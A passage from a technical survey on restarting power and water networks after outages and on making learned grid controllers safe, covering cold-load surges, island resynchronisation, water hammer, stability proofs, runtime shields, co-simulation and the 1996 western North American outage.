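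Random delays are the usual remedy. Spreading the delays evenly over ten minutes turns the chargers' sudden step into a ramp of 7 MW per minute, which gives generators and voltage regulators time to respond. The total still reaches 70 MW, so the network also needs enough capacity or a limit on how many chargers return. The delays must also differ between devices, and they won't if every charger starts its random-number generator from the same value after a restart.

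### Joining an island to the grid

Before an operator closes the switch between an island and the main grid, both sides must have nearly the same voltage and frequency. They must also be in phase, meaning that their voltages reach their peaks at the same moment. If the two voltages have the same size V but differ in phase by an angle δ, the voltage across the open switch is

2V · sin(δ/2)

When the two sides of an open switch are 10° out of phase, the voltage across it is 17% of normal voltage, and at 180° it is twice normal voltage. If the impedance between the two sides is 0.2 per unit, closing the switch produces a current of about 0.9 times the rated value at 10° and ten times the rated value at 180°. Currents that large can damage generators and trip protection on both sides.

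Reconnecting an island to the grid is hard to time because the phase difference between them keeps changing while their frequencies differ. With the island at 60.05 Hz and the grid at 60 Hz, it changes by 18° every second. If a command meant to close the switch when the two sides are in phase arrives one second late, it closes the switch 18° out of phase. A supervisory program with slow communications therefore shouldn't time the closing. It can adjust the island's generators until the two sides nearly match, then leave the closing to a relay at the switch that measures both voltages.

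IEEE 1547-2018, the main US standard for connecting small generators to the grid, limits how much a generator's voltage, frequency and phase can differ from the grid's when it connects, with tighter limits for larger installations. After a trip, a generator has to wait until the grid's voltage and frequency have stayed within a normal range for a set time. It then raises its output gradually, though smaller ones may instead return after a random delay.

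Rules for when a microgrid disconnects from the grid affect how often an island needs to be restarted. The same standard requires generators to stay connected through brief disturbances so that they don't make a shortage worse. In *Ride-through and Stability of Critical Facility Microgrids Connected to Weak Power Systems*, Montoya, Matos and colleagues simulated a 2.5-megavolt-ampere microgrid with solar panels, a battery and diesel generators on a weak grid. In one run, the grid lost 35% of its inertial generation, the heavy rotating machines that slow changes in frequency. The microgrid stayed connected as its settings required, but all its sources became unstable and tripped, and the site lost power. When the switch to the grid opened after 0.12 seconds instead, the solar panels and battery still tripped, but the diesel generators powered the site as a stable island.

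Montoya and colleagues conclude that relaxing the rule in a few extreme cases would help critical sites. They simulated only one microgrid, with an older type of inverter synchronisation, and did not simulate how the wider grid would be affected if many sites separated early. An AI controller that decides when to separate would face the same trade-off between its own site and the wider grid, and one trained only to protect its site would probably separate too readily.

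Joining or leaving the main grid also changes the loop gain. An inverter with k = 1.5 might shift the voltage by 0.3% per unit of reactive power on the main grid and by 0.8% in the island. Under the simple rule from the previous section, the same policy then settles on the main grid, where its loop gain is 0.45, and oscillates in the island, where it is 1.2. The usual remedy is to change the controller's settings when the switch opens or closes. For a learned policy, this could mean training a separate policy for each state or one policy for both, and providing a reliable signal of which state applies.

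### Pumps and pressure waves

A power failure stops pumps abruptly, and moving water has momentum. When the flow in a pipe changes suddenly, a pressure wave travels along the pipe, an effect known as water hammer. The Joukowsky equation gives its size:

Δp = ρ · a · Δv

Here ρ is the density of water, a is the wave speed and Δv is the change in flow speed. Stopping a flow of 1 metre per second in a pipe with a wave speed of 1,200 metres per second produces a surge of 1,000 × 1,200 × 1 = 1.2 million pascals, or 12 bar. A water main may normally operate at only 3 to 5 bar.

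When a valve closes, pressure rises upstream of it, and when a pump stops, pressure falls downstream of it. If the pressure falls far enough, the water vaporises and leaves a pocket in the pipe. When the pocket collapses, the columns of water on either side collide and send out another surge. Restarting pumps too early can add to pressure waves that are still travelling, and air that entered the pipe during the outage is a further complication.

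The full surge occurs if the flow stops before the pressure wave has travelled to the far end of the pipe and back. In a 3-kilometre pipe, the round trip takes 5 seconds. Utilities therefore close valves slowly and raise pump speeds gradually. Neither measure works when a pump suddenly loses power, so many systems also have air vessels or surge tanks to absorb the wave.

Widely used water-network models, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency's EPANET, leave out pressure waves. They treat the flow as quasi-steady, meaning it settles immediately into a new balance after each change. This is reasonable for planning a day of pumping and saves a great deal of computing. A model that follows the wave through 12-metre sections of pipe needs a time step of 0.01 seconds, or 8.64 million steps per day, while a quasi-steady model with five-minute steps needs 288.

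A policy trained in a quasi-steady simulator can learn to stop a pump instantly whenever the electricity price rises, because its reward doesn't reflect the resulting surge. The designers can add a penalty for rapid switching, but a ramp limit in the pump's own drive is more dependable because it applies whatever the policy does. A grid operator's program that restores power to a district also restarts the pumps there, and it probably has no model of the pipes.

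### The order of restart

Some equipment can't start until other equipment is running. Most solar inverters need an existing voltage to follow, pumps need electricity, and many controllers need a working communications link. *A Black Start Strategy for Hydrogen-integrated Renewable Grids with Energy Storage Systems* (2025) models such dependencies as constraints in an optimisation problem. In its model, generators and fuel cells that can start by themselves go first, and a line can carry power only after a substation at one of its ends has power.

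When several AI controllers restart, their order also determines which ones are active together. Ten controllers can be on or off in 1,024 combinations, and each combination can have its own loop gains. For example, a network that is stable with all ten running may be unstable while the battery that steadies the voltage is still offline. Operators can fix the order so that a restart test needs to cover only the combinations that occur in that sequence.

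### What learned restoration programs leave out

Researchers have also trained programs to choose the restart sequence. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) favours model-free RL because accurate network models are hard to derive, although a simulator used for training is itself such a model. *Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Load Restoration* (2023) lists cold load pickup among the uncertainties that make learning preferable to optimisation, but several RL and language-model programs from 2025 and 2026 omit it.

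In *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience*, Abdeen, Gill and Jin (2026) trained a policy that adapts to a new outage after a few practice episodes. On simulated networks with 13 and 123 nodes, it improved a standard measure of interruption time by 27% to 41% compared with other methods. The simulation keeps each customer's demand constant, ignores fast dynamics, and begins with the network already live and all local sources synchronised. Abdeen and colleagues justify constant demand partly by arguing that demand is more predictable in an emergency, but in the heater example demand more than triples after an outage. They also report that the policy learned by itself to reconnect customers gradually when forecasts of renewable power were poor. Gradual reconnection might soften a cold-load surge, but the simulations didn't test this.

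Dolatyabi and colleagues divided a simulated network of about 8,500 nodes into ten microgrids, each controlled by its own policy. After every switching action, a simulator calculated the new steady state, with penalties for breaking voltage, line or generation limits. The policies used about 96% of the 2,400 kilowatts of local generation. This is a good result if demand stays constant, but if demand from the reconnected customers exceeded expectations by more than about 4%, the generators could not meet it.

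*An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) uses several copies of the language model GPT-5.4 to propose and compare restoration plans. The program can choose only from a list of valid actions, such as closing a switch or starting a generator, and a conventional calculation checks voltages and line loadings after each one. The program restored more priority-weighted demand than two RL methods and a search algorithm in all six test settings. It took an average of 26 minutes per outage, for at most 10 or 15 actions, which is slow but perhaps acceptable for advising an operator.

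These checks catch violations only in the steady state that follows an action. They don't cover the surge from cold loads or check that two islands match before they join. When an action breaks a limit, the simulator cancels it, restores the previous state and deducts a penalty. On a real grid, an operator can also reopen a switch, but by then the surge has happened and a relay may have disconnected the whole island.

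Leaving out fast dynamics is especially risky for a program designed to restore as much demand as possible. *Deep Learning based Model-free Robust Load Restoration to Enhance Bulk System Resilience* (2021) found that the best restoration plans normally lie close to the frequency limit. If the program doesn't account for this limit, its plans can exceed it.

*Synchronization-Safe Dynamic Microgrid Formation for DER-Led Distribution System Restoration* (Bai, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) includes much more of the physics and gives the neural network less control. The network suggests part of a starting solution, and a conventional optimiser completes the plan. The optimiser's constraints limit how far and how fast the frequency may change when customers reconnect. Two islands may join only when their frequencies match within a set tolerance and no power would flow through the switch when it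 closes. Each island may merge with only one other at a time, which limits the surge of current through the batteries that maintain the voltage. Bai and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 123-node network. A poor suggestion from the neural network should mainly add computing time, because the optimiser still has to satisfy every constraint. However, the optimiser can enforce only the limits included in its equations.

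## Mathematical proofs and runtime limits for learned controllers

Before installing a learned controller, designers can restrict its policy to a form for which a mathematical proof of safety covers every version that training might produce. While the controller runs, a separate program can check each action and replace unsafe ones. Both methods rely on a model of the infrastructure network, so either can fail if the model omits a connection.

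### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function gives every state of a system a number, V, that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and keeps falling until the system reaches the target. The energy of a marble rolling to rest in a bowl behaves roughly like this. Finding such a function proves that the system settles at the target from every starting state, as long as the system can't leave the region where V falls. The proof doesn't require simulating each starting state.

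Take an inverter that adjusts its output in increments, here by −g(v) at each step, where v is the voltage deviation and g is the curve it has learned. With x as in the earlier examples and a constant disturbance,

v(next) = v − x · g(v)

The function V = v² falls at every step if x · g(v) has the same sign as v and less than twice its magnitude. This always holds if g is zero at v = 0 and its slope stays between 0 and 2/x. Any curve g that meets these conditions keeps the system stable, even if training goes badly. Researchers call such policies stable by construction.

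The slope limits must be built into the neural network. One common design has a single layer of units that switch on one after another as the input grows, each adding its weight to the slope of the output. Weights of 2, −1.5 and 1 give slopes of 2, 0.5 and 1.5, so the curve always rises. Weights of 2 and −3 would give a second slope of −1, so the curve would fall. To prevent this, the training program adjusts the slopes directly, never lets them go below zero, and calculates the weights from the differences between them. It could enforce an upper limit in the same way.

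### The theorem for frequency control

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, used this design for inverters that steady the grid's frequency. In their model, the frequency deviation ω at each node changes according to

M · dω/dt = p − D · ω − u(ω) − (power flowing to neighbouring nodes)

where M is the inertia of the rotating machines, p is the net power fed in at the node, D is the natural damping, and u is the power that the learned controller takes out in response. The power flowing to a neighbour depends on the sine of the phase angle between the two nodes.

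They proved that if every u rises with the local frequency deviation, the grid returns to its equilibrium at an exponential rate. Their Lyapunov function is the energy of the rotating machines plus the energy stored in the phase angles, with a small correction. Each controller takes power out when the frequency is too high and puts power in when it is too low, which drains this energy. The proof rests on these assumptions:

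- Voltages stay at their nominal size, and reactive power has no effect.
- Lines lose no energy.
- Generators follow the equation above, with positive damping and no separate turbine dynamics.
- The power fed in at each node stays constant after the disturbance.
- Each controller reads its local frequency exactly and responds at once, by a rule that doesn't change over time.
- An equilibrium exists, and connected nodes start less than 90° apart in phase.

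The condition on u sets no upper limit on its slope and doesn't depend on the layout of the network. An engineer could therefore add another controller of the same type without repeating the analysis. A controller with power limits can also meet the condition, because a curve that flattens out still never slopes the wrong way.

The theorem covers slightly more starting states than its proof supports. The proof shows that V falls while connected nodes are less than 90° apart, but not that they stay that close after a violent disturbance. Two generators that start in phase at very different speeds will soon be more than 90° apart. However, Cui and colleagues tested their policies on a simulated 39-node grid with detailed models of generators, turbines and frequency measurement. The policies remained stable even though several of the assumptions no longer held.

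### The theorem for voltage control

Shi, Qu and colleagues proved a similar result for voltage in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control* (2021). Each inverter leaves its reactive power unchanged while the voltage is within the permitted band. Outside the band, it adjusts its reactive power to counter the error, and does so faster when the error is larger. Under this rule, all the voltages return to the band from any starting point.

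This proof assumes a tree-shaped network whose lines all have positive reactance, a linear model of power flow without losses, and a constant disturbance. It also requires a controller at every node, a smooth curve, an immediate and continuous response, and an output that can grow without limit. The last requirement is the least realistic, because real inverters have fixed capacity. If all the inverters on a line reach their limits on a sunny afternoon, the voltage can stay too high even though every policy has the right shape.

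In the case study, only five of 56 nodes had a controller. The learned policies still returned the voltage to the allowed band in every test, taking 32 steps on average, compared with 48 for a conventional linear rule. Policies trained without the constraint left the voltage outside the band in 30–40% of tests.

Real inverters act in steps, and Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control*, extended the proof to cover this. The slope now needs an upper limit as well. If every inverter uses the same slope k, the condition is

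k · ΔT · λmax(X) < 2

where ΔT is the time between steps and λmax(X) is the largest eigenvalue of the network's sensitivity matrix, as before. Feng and colleagues point out that inverters typically sample thousands of times a second, which makes the limit so high that it rarely matters. They therefore build only the direction of the slope into the neural network. Their own simulations use a step of one second, however, at which the limit is a thousand times lower than at one millisecond, and they had to check each trained policy against it separately.

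The theorem guarantees that the voltage eventually returns to the band, but it doesn't limit how long this takes. A guaranteed rate of recovery requires tighter upper and lower limits on the slope.

### When someone connects another inverter

The two inverters that oscillated at a shared node, with x = 0.3 and k = 2, settle if they act in increments. With one step per unit of time, k · λmax has to stay below 2. Each inverter at the node adds 0.6, so the two together reach 1.2.

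| Inverters at the node | k · λmax | Multiplier per step | A 1% deviation after ten steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −0.2 | Less than 0.0001 |
| 3 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 2.4 | −1.4 | 29, unless the inverters reach their limits first |

The guarantee holds for up to three inverters. Connecting a fourth voids it, even though the first three still have the policies that the engineers checked, because the proof applies to those policies only on the original network. To restore the guarantee, the utility would have to reduce k below 1.67 on all four inverters.

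The continuous-time theorem would have allowed the fourth inverter, and it may be the better guide for fast devices. If each inverter makes a thousand small corrections per second instead of one large one, k is a thousand times smaller at each step and the node can support thousands of inverters. This higher limit doesn't apply to controllers that wait for a measurement from elsewhere or update once a minute.

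If a node might one day have ten inverters, a utility could set k below 0.67 from the start. The guarantee would then hold until an eleventh was added, but the response would be slower today. Designers also have a reason to fit limits closely to the current network. In later work on voltage, Cui and colleagues reduced the average cost by about 5% by calculating a separate slope limit for each inverter instead of one limit for all. Because these limits are fitted to one network, they probably leave less room for new devices.

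### Verifying a trained network

Neural-network verification works on an ordinary trained policy and doesn't require a curve of a special shape. An engineer states a property, such as "whenever the voltage is between 1.05 and 1.10 per unit, the inverter absorbs at least 3 units", and a solver searches for an input that violates it. In the most common type of network, each neuron is either off or passes its input through unchanged. The output is a linear function for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, so the solver can represent each neuron's state as a yes-or-no variable in an optimisation problem.

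If the solver finishes without finding a counterexample, the property holds at every voltage in the range, including those a test would miss. The number of patterns to check doubles with each unit, so 50 units have about 10¹⁵. Solvers can rule out most patterns in groups, but a large network may still take too long. Faster methods calculate only the range of values each unit can take, and they sometimes fail to prove a property that is true.

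Such a proof covers only a single decision. For example, a solver might prove that an inverter always opposes the voltage error and never uses more than 12 units. In the original two-inverter example, the voltage oscillates even though both inverters have this property at every step.

To cover a sequence of decisions, the engineer has to add a model of the power network, calculate every voltage that could follow the first step, and use that set as the input for the second. Overestimates compound, so if each step makes the set 10% too large, it is almost seven times too large after 20 steps. A Lyapunov function V avoids this, because the solver only has to prove that V falls in a single step from every state in a region bounded by a fixed value of V. The result then holds for a sequence of any length. The proof still depends on the model of the power network, so a new inverter can invalidate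 it.

### Barrier functions and shields

A control barrier function measures how far a system is from a limit. For a water tank that must keep at least 2 metres for firefighting, it could be h = level − 2. A filter between the policy and the pumps then enforces a rule such as

h(next) ≥ 0.8 · h

With the tank at 2.5 metres, h is 0.5, so the next level must be at least 2.4 metres. If the policy proposes switching off all the pumps and the model predicts a level of 2.2 metres, the filter searches for the smallest change to that action that keeps the level at or above 2.4 metres, such as running one pump at half speed. With the tank at 5 metres, the level may fall to 4.4 metres in one step, so the filter rarely interferes. The level can approach the limit, but the drop allowed in each step shrinks as it gets closer.

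A filter only works if some available action always satisfies the rule. If a burst main drains the tank faster than all the pumps can fill it, no filter can keep the level up. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (2021), Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues applied barrier functions to an emergency in which a program disconnects some customers so that the voltage can recover elsewhere. Conventional schemes often disconnect far more demand than necessary. The researchers tested their method in simulation on a 39-node grid.

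A shield does a similar job when the choices are discrete, such as which line to switch off. It simulates the proposed action and substitutes another if the action would break a limit. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a shield in Grid2Op, a simulator in which a program operates a transmission grid step by step. Malik trained policies on a 14-node grid and compared a flat policy, which chooses grid actions directly, with a hierarchical one. In the hierarchical policy, a learned upper layer selects from a short list of switching actions, and a fixed lower layer carries them out. The shield simulates one step ahead and blocks any action that would push a line over its thermal limit.

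Malik tested the policies after a forced line outage on the 14-node grid and, without retraining, on a larger grid with 59 lines. Each run ended after 200 steps, or earlier if the grid collapsed. A line loading of 1.00 means the line is at its thermal limit.

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line outage, 14 nodes | Flat policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
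| Line outage, 14 nodes | Flat policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Line outage, 14 nodes | Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | Flat policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Larger grid | Shield without hierarchy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Larger grid | Hierarchical policy without shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Larger grid | Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

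After an outage, the shield tripled the flat policy's survival time, but peak loading still averaged 14% above the limit the shield was supposed to enforce. The outage may have overloaded a line before the policy could act, or there may have been no available action that could clear the overload. The hierarchical policy did much better, probably mostly because of the hierarchy, since its shield blocked only one action in every four runs. Malik did not report results for a hierarchical policy without a shield in this test, so the test can't confirm this explanation.

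On the larger grid, every version survived all 200 steps, and the flat policy did almost as well as the full system. These runs don't support Malik's conclusion that flat policies are insufficient for safety-critical grid control. The paper also describes the shield inconsistently. It gives the loading limit as 1.0 in one place and 0.98 in another, and it describes the replacement for a blocked action sometimes as the nearest safe action and sometimes as no action. This difference matters after an outage, when doing nothing may allow an overload to spread. The text also contains a leftover drafting note about replacing its figures, so the numbers need independent confirmation.

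The shield also made its predictions with the simulator's own model, an advantage it would not have on a real grid. Malik acknowledges that a real installation would need a fast and reliable substitute for that model.

### Handing over to a backup

In the simplex arrangement, a learned policy runs the system in normal conditions and a simpler backup controller takes over near the limits. The safety argument depends mainly on the backup, so the learned policy can be too complicated to verify, or can even keep learning.

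*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) describes a recent version for robots. The designer defines a set of safe states and a smaller set inside it where the learned policy may operate. If voltage must stay within 5% of nominal, for example, the smaller set might end at 4%. When the state reaches this inner boundary, a monitoring program switches to the backup. The backup must keep the system within the outer limit, use only actions that the equipment can carry out, and return the state to the inner set before its period of control ends. The learned policy then resumes control and also trains on data from the recovery.

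The gap between 4% and 5% is a buffer for delays in measurement, computing, communication and equipment. If the voltage can move 0.5 percentage points per second and the backup takes 1.5 seconds to have any effect, the delay uses up 0.75 points and leaves 0.25 for the recovery. A delay of two seconds would use up the whole buffer.

Mao and colleagues tested the arrangement on a four-legged robot and a cart balancing a pole, where one controller runs one machine. On a power network, the backup would also have to work alongside other controllers it doesn't control.

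### When the safeguard's model is wrong

A shield or backup inherits the errors of the model it uses. Suppose each of the four inverters at the shared node has its own shield, which blocks any action predicted to move the voltage more than 5% from nominal. Each shield's model treats the other inverters' output as constant. At a deviation of 1%, each shield predicts that its own inverter will reduce the deviation to 0.4% and allows the action. All four inverters then lower the voltage by 0.6 percentage points each, and the deviation becomes −1.4%.

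The deviation keeps growing, and on the fifth step it goes from 3.8% to −5.4%. Just before this step, every shield predicts a deviation of about 1.5%, and none has blocked anything.

Engineers can add safety margins to runtime protection, but a margin has to be at least as large as the prediction error, which here is 1.8 times the current deviation. Lowering each shield's limit from 5% to 3% would change nothing, because the prediction of 1.5% is still well below it. An engineer would be unlikely to choose a large enough margin without already suspecting that other inverters were responding. Margins are more useful for errors of roughly known size, such as sensor noise or an uncertain cable resistance.

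A better answer is to check the model while the system runs. After the first step, each shield can compare its prediction of 0.4% with the measured −1.4%. If each then reduces its inverter's k from 2 to 0.5, the multiplier for all four becomes 0.4 and the oscillation dies out. A passing cloud can cause a similar mismatch, so the shields might wait for three mismatches in a row before acting. By then the deviation would be 2.7%, still within the limit. This check works without identifying what is missing from the model, but it must detect the mismatch early enough to act before a limit is broken. A coupling that appears only during a restart may not leave enough time.

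Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, build this kind of caution into the policy. They train it on many simulated versions of a system, alongside a second network that uses recent measurements to estimate which version the policy is controlling. The policy acts cautiously while this estimate is poor and becomes less cautious as it improves. They also prove that if two systems need different actions in the same measured state, a policy without such an estimate must lose at least half the benefit of the right action in one of them, however much data it has. This limit applies to a microgrid that needs different responses when connected to the main grid than when running as an island.

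The estimate comes from simulated examples, and it is unclear how well it would work for a connection that none of them contained. The basic safety constraint limits the expected total safety violation over time, which can allow an occasional serious violation. Han and Feng designed the method for cyber-physical systems in general, with autonomous vehicles as one example, so it would need separate testing on a power network.

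### The handover as a restart

A backup controller that takes over has many of the same problems as equipment returning after an outage, including windup. It also always starts near a limit, because approaching the limit triggers the handover. Bumpless transfer solves only part of this, because it carries over the previous controller's output, which may have pushed the system towards the limit. Moving away from that output gradually uses up the buffer, while a sudden change disturbs the network.

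Returning control to the learned policy can also cause problems. If the backup hands over at 3.9% and the learned policy pushes the voltage back to 4%, the two can alternate indefinitely. Switching between two controllers at the wrong moments can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. A Lyapunov function that decreases under both controllers rules out this instability. If designers can't find one, they can require the voltage to return to, say, 2% before the learned policy resumes, and set a minimum time between handovers.

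On a shared network, one disturbance could also trigger hundreds of backups in the same second. Random delays are harder to use than after an outage, because each backup can wait only as long as its buffer allows. A realistic test would therefore start the backup at the edge of its buffer, with neighbouring backups taking over at the same moment.

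## Simulating coupled infrastructure and checking simulations against recorded events

The network model used in a proof, a shield or a training run is usually a computer simulation if the network has more than a few nodes. Engineers have compared some of these simulations with recordings of real disturbances, and the two often matched poorly.

### What power simulations leave out

A steady-state power-flow program finds the voltages at which the power entering every node equals the power leaving it. The calculation doesn't involve time, so it doesn't show whether the network ever reaches that balance. For the two inverters that oscillate at a shared node, the program would report their equilibrium, d/2.2, but not the oscillation.

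A phasor simulation follows generators as they speed up and slow down. It describes each voltage only by its size and phase angle, assuming that the voltage stays close to a smooth wave at 50 or 60 Hz and that the three phases stay balanced. A typical time step is a quarter of a cycle, or about 4 milliseconds at 60 Hz. An inverter can detect an overvoltage and shut down in less than one step.

An electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation calculates the voltage and current waveforms, typically in steps of tens of microseconds. With 50-microsecond steps, one simulated second takes 20,000 steps, compared with 240 in a phasor simulation. An EMT simulation is detailed enough to include an inverter's phase-locked loop, the software that tracks the phase of the grid's voltage. However, the engineer needs an accurate copy of the inverter's control code, which usually has to come from the manufacturer.

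| Simulation | Typical step | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady-state power flow | None | Overloaded lines, voltages outside their limits | All dynamics, including oscillations |
| Phasor | About 4 milliseconds | Swings between generators over several seconds | Events within a cycle, most fast inverter controls |
| Electromagnetic transient | Tens of microseconds | Inverter controls and protection | Any function missing from the manufacturer's model |

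The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the continent's grids. Its report *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) lists nine causes of solar inverter tripping in past disturbances. A phasor simulation can accurately represent one of them, a trip caused by a sudden jump in phase. An electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation can represent eight. The ninth involves relays on the plant's internal lines, and EMT programs had very few models of those relays.

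The microgrid study by Montoya and colleagues gives an example that depends on this detail. In one EMT run, a fault on the main grid halved the voltage at the microgrid for 0.16 seconds. The inverters reached their current limits, and their phase-locked loops could no longer track the phase of the grid voltage. The microgrid, whose ride-through settings required it to stay connected, blacked out.

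Small changes in the grid's strength at the connection, measured by the short-circuit ratio, also altered the outcome. After the grid lost 30% of its inertial generation, the microgrid formed a stable island at a ratio of 2.2 but blacked out at 1.83. The simulation used generic inverter models, so a commercial inverter might fail at a different ratio or not at all.

### How co-simulation works

No standard program solves the equations of a power grid and a water network together, and the two owners may not want to share their models anyway. Co-simulation runs a separate solver for each and exchanges selected values between them. HELICS, an open-source tool from US national laboratories, coordinates such exchanges. A simple run with a power simulator and a water simulator proceeds like this:

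1. The power simulator publishes the voltage at the pumping station, and the water simulator publishes the pumps' electricity demand.
2. HELICS lets each simulator advance to the next exchange time.
3. The power simulator calculates this interval with the pumps' demand held at its last value.
4. The water simulator calculates the same interval with the voltage held at its last value.
5. Both publish their new values, and the cycle repeats.

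The exchange interval adds a delay, because each simulator works with a value that gets older until the next exchange. Like a real delay in a feedback loop, this can make a stable system oscillate in the simulation. Suppose one simulator contains a controller and the other a network, and the real controller continuously corrects a voltage error at a rate of K = 1 per second, so the error decays smoothly. In the co-simulation, the correction stays fixed between exchanges, so each interval of Δ seconds multiplies the error by 1 − KΔ. With an interval of 0.5 seconds, the multiplier is 0.5 and the error still decays smoothly. With 1.5 seconds, it is −0.5, and the error swings back and forth as it dies out. With 2.5 seconds, it is −1.5, and the simulation shows a growing oscillation that the real system doesn't have.

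The interval between exchanges can also hide a real oscillation. The two inverters with x = 0.3 and k = 2 both act once a second and together multiply any deviation by −1.2 each time. Each can be run in its own simulator, with the other's output held constant between exchanges. If the simulators exchange values every second, the result is correct. If they exchange every two seconds, each inverter first overcorrects to −1.2 times its starting output. A second later, it reacts to its own overcorrection while the other's output is still held at its starting value, so its output becomes −0.6 × (−1.2 + 1) = 0.12 times what it was at the start. After ten seconds, the real deviation is six times its original size, but the simulated one has almost disappeared.

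Engineers commonly check an interval by halving it and running the simulation again. In this example, the pair looks stable at both four seconds and two, so halving the interval would not reveal the problem. Engineers would have to reduce it to one second, the inverters' own time step. The interval can also hide or distort regular swings in demand. If a data centre's demand swings once per second and the simulators also exchange values once per second, the demand looks constant. At an interval of 0.9 seconds, it appears to swing once every nine seconds.

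HELICS can also repeat an exchange at a single point in simulated time until the values from both sides agree, which removes the artificial delay. The modeller then has to add any real communication delay.

### Pumps that need power and a power station that needs water

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a district uses 248 MW. A local power station produces 200 MW, and power lines can import up to 100 MW more. One of these lines fails, which cuts the import limit to 40 MW and leaves the district 8 MW short. An AI controller has to disconnect some demand, and it chooses a water works that draws 8 MW through a single switch. A power-flow program shows that supply and demand now balance and that every line is within its limit.

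The water works also fills the power station's cooling basin, which holds enough water for 20 minutes at full output. When the basin is empty, the station has to shut down, leaving 40 MW of supply for 240 MW of demand. Each megawatt saved at the water works removes 25 MW of generation 20 minutes later.

A co-simulation that exchanges values every five minutes would show this in time. At the first exchange after the switching, the water simulator receives the information that the pumps have no power, and five minutes later the basin is down to 75%. A controller that receives the basin level could still reconnect the water works and disconnect 8 MW elsewhere. A policy trained only in the power simulator doesn't receive the basin level, and its reward would have favoured disconnecting the water works because that one switch covers the whole shortage.

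A five-minute interval between exchanges is short enough for the basin but too long for a sudden loss of power. If the pumps lose power, they could keep running in the water simulator for up to five minutes. HELICS can pass on such a change as soon as it happens instead of at the next scheduled exchange. To detect water hammer when the pumps stop, the water simulator would also have to calculate pressure waves.

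### Does coupling make failures worse?

Network theorists have studied this question with much simpler models. In *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues modelled two networks in which every node depends on one node in the other, as a power substation might depend on a communications router. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected part of its own network. When some nodes fail at random, their partners fail too. These failures cut off other nodes, whose partners then fail, and the process repeats until no more nodes are cut off.

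For two random networks with k links per node on average, the share P of nodes that still work at the end satisfies

P = p · (1 − e^(−kP))²

where p is the share of nodes that survived the initial damage. In a single network the bracket is not squared. With k = 4, a single network keeps a large connected part until 75% of its nodes have failed, and that part shrinks gradually to nothing. The coupled pair collapses when about 39% have failed. Just before this point about 31% of the nodes still work, and just after it almost none do.

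This explains how a small amount of extra damage can cause a total failure. But the model leaves out voltages, flows and operators, and in it a failure in one network always disables a node in the other. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), Korkali, Veneman and colleagues compared this kind of model with more physical ones, which included power flows and a communications network that helped operators control the grid during a cascade. In all but the most extreme case, more coupling between the two networks made the system less vulnerable.

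The two results differ mainly because coupling in the first model can only spread failures, while in the second it also carries measurements and commands. A link between an AI controller and a grid does both. Whether the link reduces risk overall depends on how the equipment behaves when the link fails, which a model of connections alone doesn't include.

### Digital twins and recalibration

A digital twin is a simulation that receives live measurements from the network it models, while an ordinary simulation relies on the network designers' records. The twin can therefore start each calculation from the network's present state, and engineers can correct its parameters when its predictions drift. NASPI, a North American group that promotes precisely timed grid measurements, notes that power plants and grids change over time, so their models need repeated checks.

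Engineers recalibrate a digital twin by comparing its predictions with measurements of the same event and adjusting uncertain values, such as line reactances, to minimize the difference. They then test the result on an event not used in the adjustment. This works well when a parameter is wrong, but if the twin is missing a connection, the procedure may distort its existing parameters instead.

Suppose a utility's twin includes only the first of the two inverters. To recalibrate the twin, the utility raises that inverter's output by one unit, holds it there and waits for the voltage to settle. The true sensitivity x is 0.3, but the second inverter responds and cancels part of the change, so the voltage rises by only 0.3/1.6, or about 0.19%. The engineers lower x in the twin to 0.19, and the twin then correctly predicts every later test of this kind.

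However, recalibration made the twin's prediction of stability worse. The first inverter's loop gain in the twin fell from 0.6 to 0.375, while the loop gain of the real pair is 1.2. A faster recording would have exposed the error, because the voltage first rises by the full 0.3% and falls back only when the second inverter acts.

### The western North American outage of 10 August 1996

Grid engineers had a similar argument about whether a model that fits a recording of a real event is right. On 10 August 1996 the grid of western North America broke into four islands, and about 7.5 million customers lost power. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) tried to reproduce the outage in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*. All three worked for the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the transmission network in the Pacific Northwest.

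Several lines were already out of service that afternoon when faulty protection began to trip 13 generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant. Power started to swing between the north and south of the grid about once every four seconds. The swings grew, and after 75 seconds the lines between Oregon and California opened.

When Kosterev and colleagues ran this sequence in the standard phasor model, which the region's utilities had assembled from their own data, the swings died out. In a discussion printed with the paper, engineers at Powertech Labs put the model's damping at 8.1%, meaning each swing was about 40% smaller than the one before. In the recordings, damping fell from about zero to −7.62%, at which each swing is about 60% larger than the last. The model also showed no decline in voltage, and its frequency dip was only 60% as deep as the real one.

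Kosterev and colleagues made five changes to get the simulation to match the recorded event. The first was a detailed model of the Pacific DC Intertie, a 1,361-kilometre direct-current line that ends near Los Angeles. The standard model represented the line with simple controls and two terminals instead of its actual four. As the voltage fell, the line's older converters lost control of their current in the lower part of each voltage swing and regained it in the upper part. The power on the line began to swing too, which worsened the oscillation.

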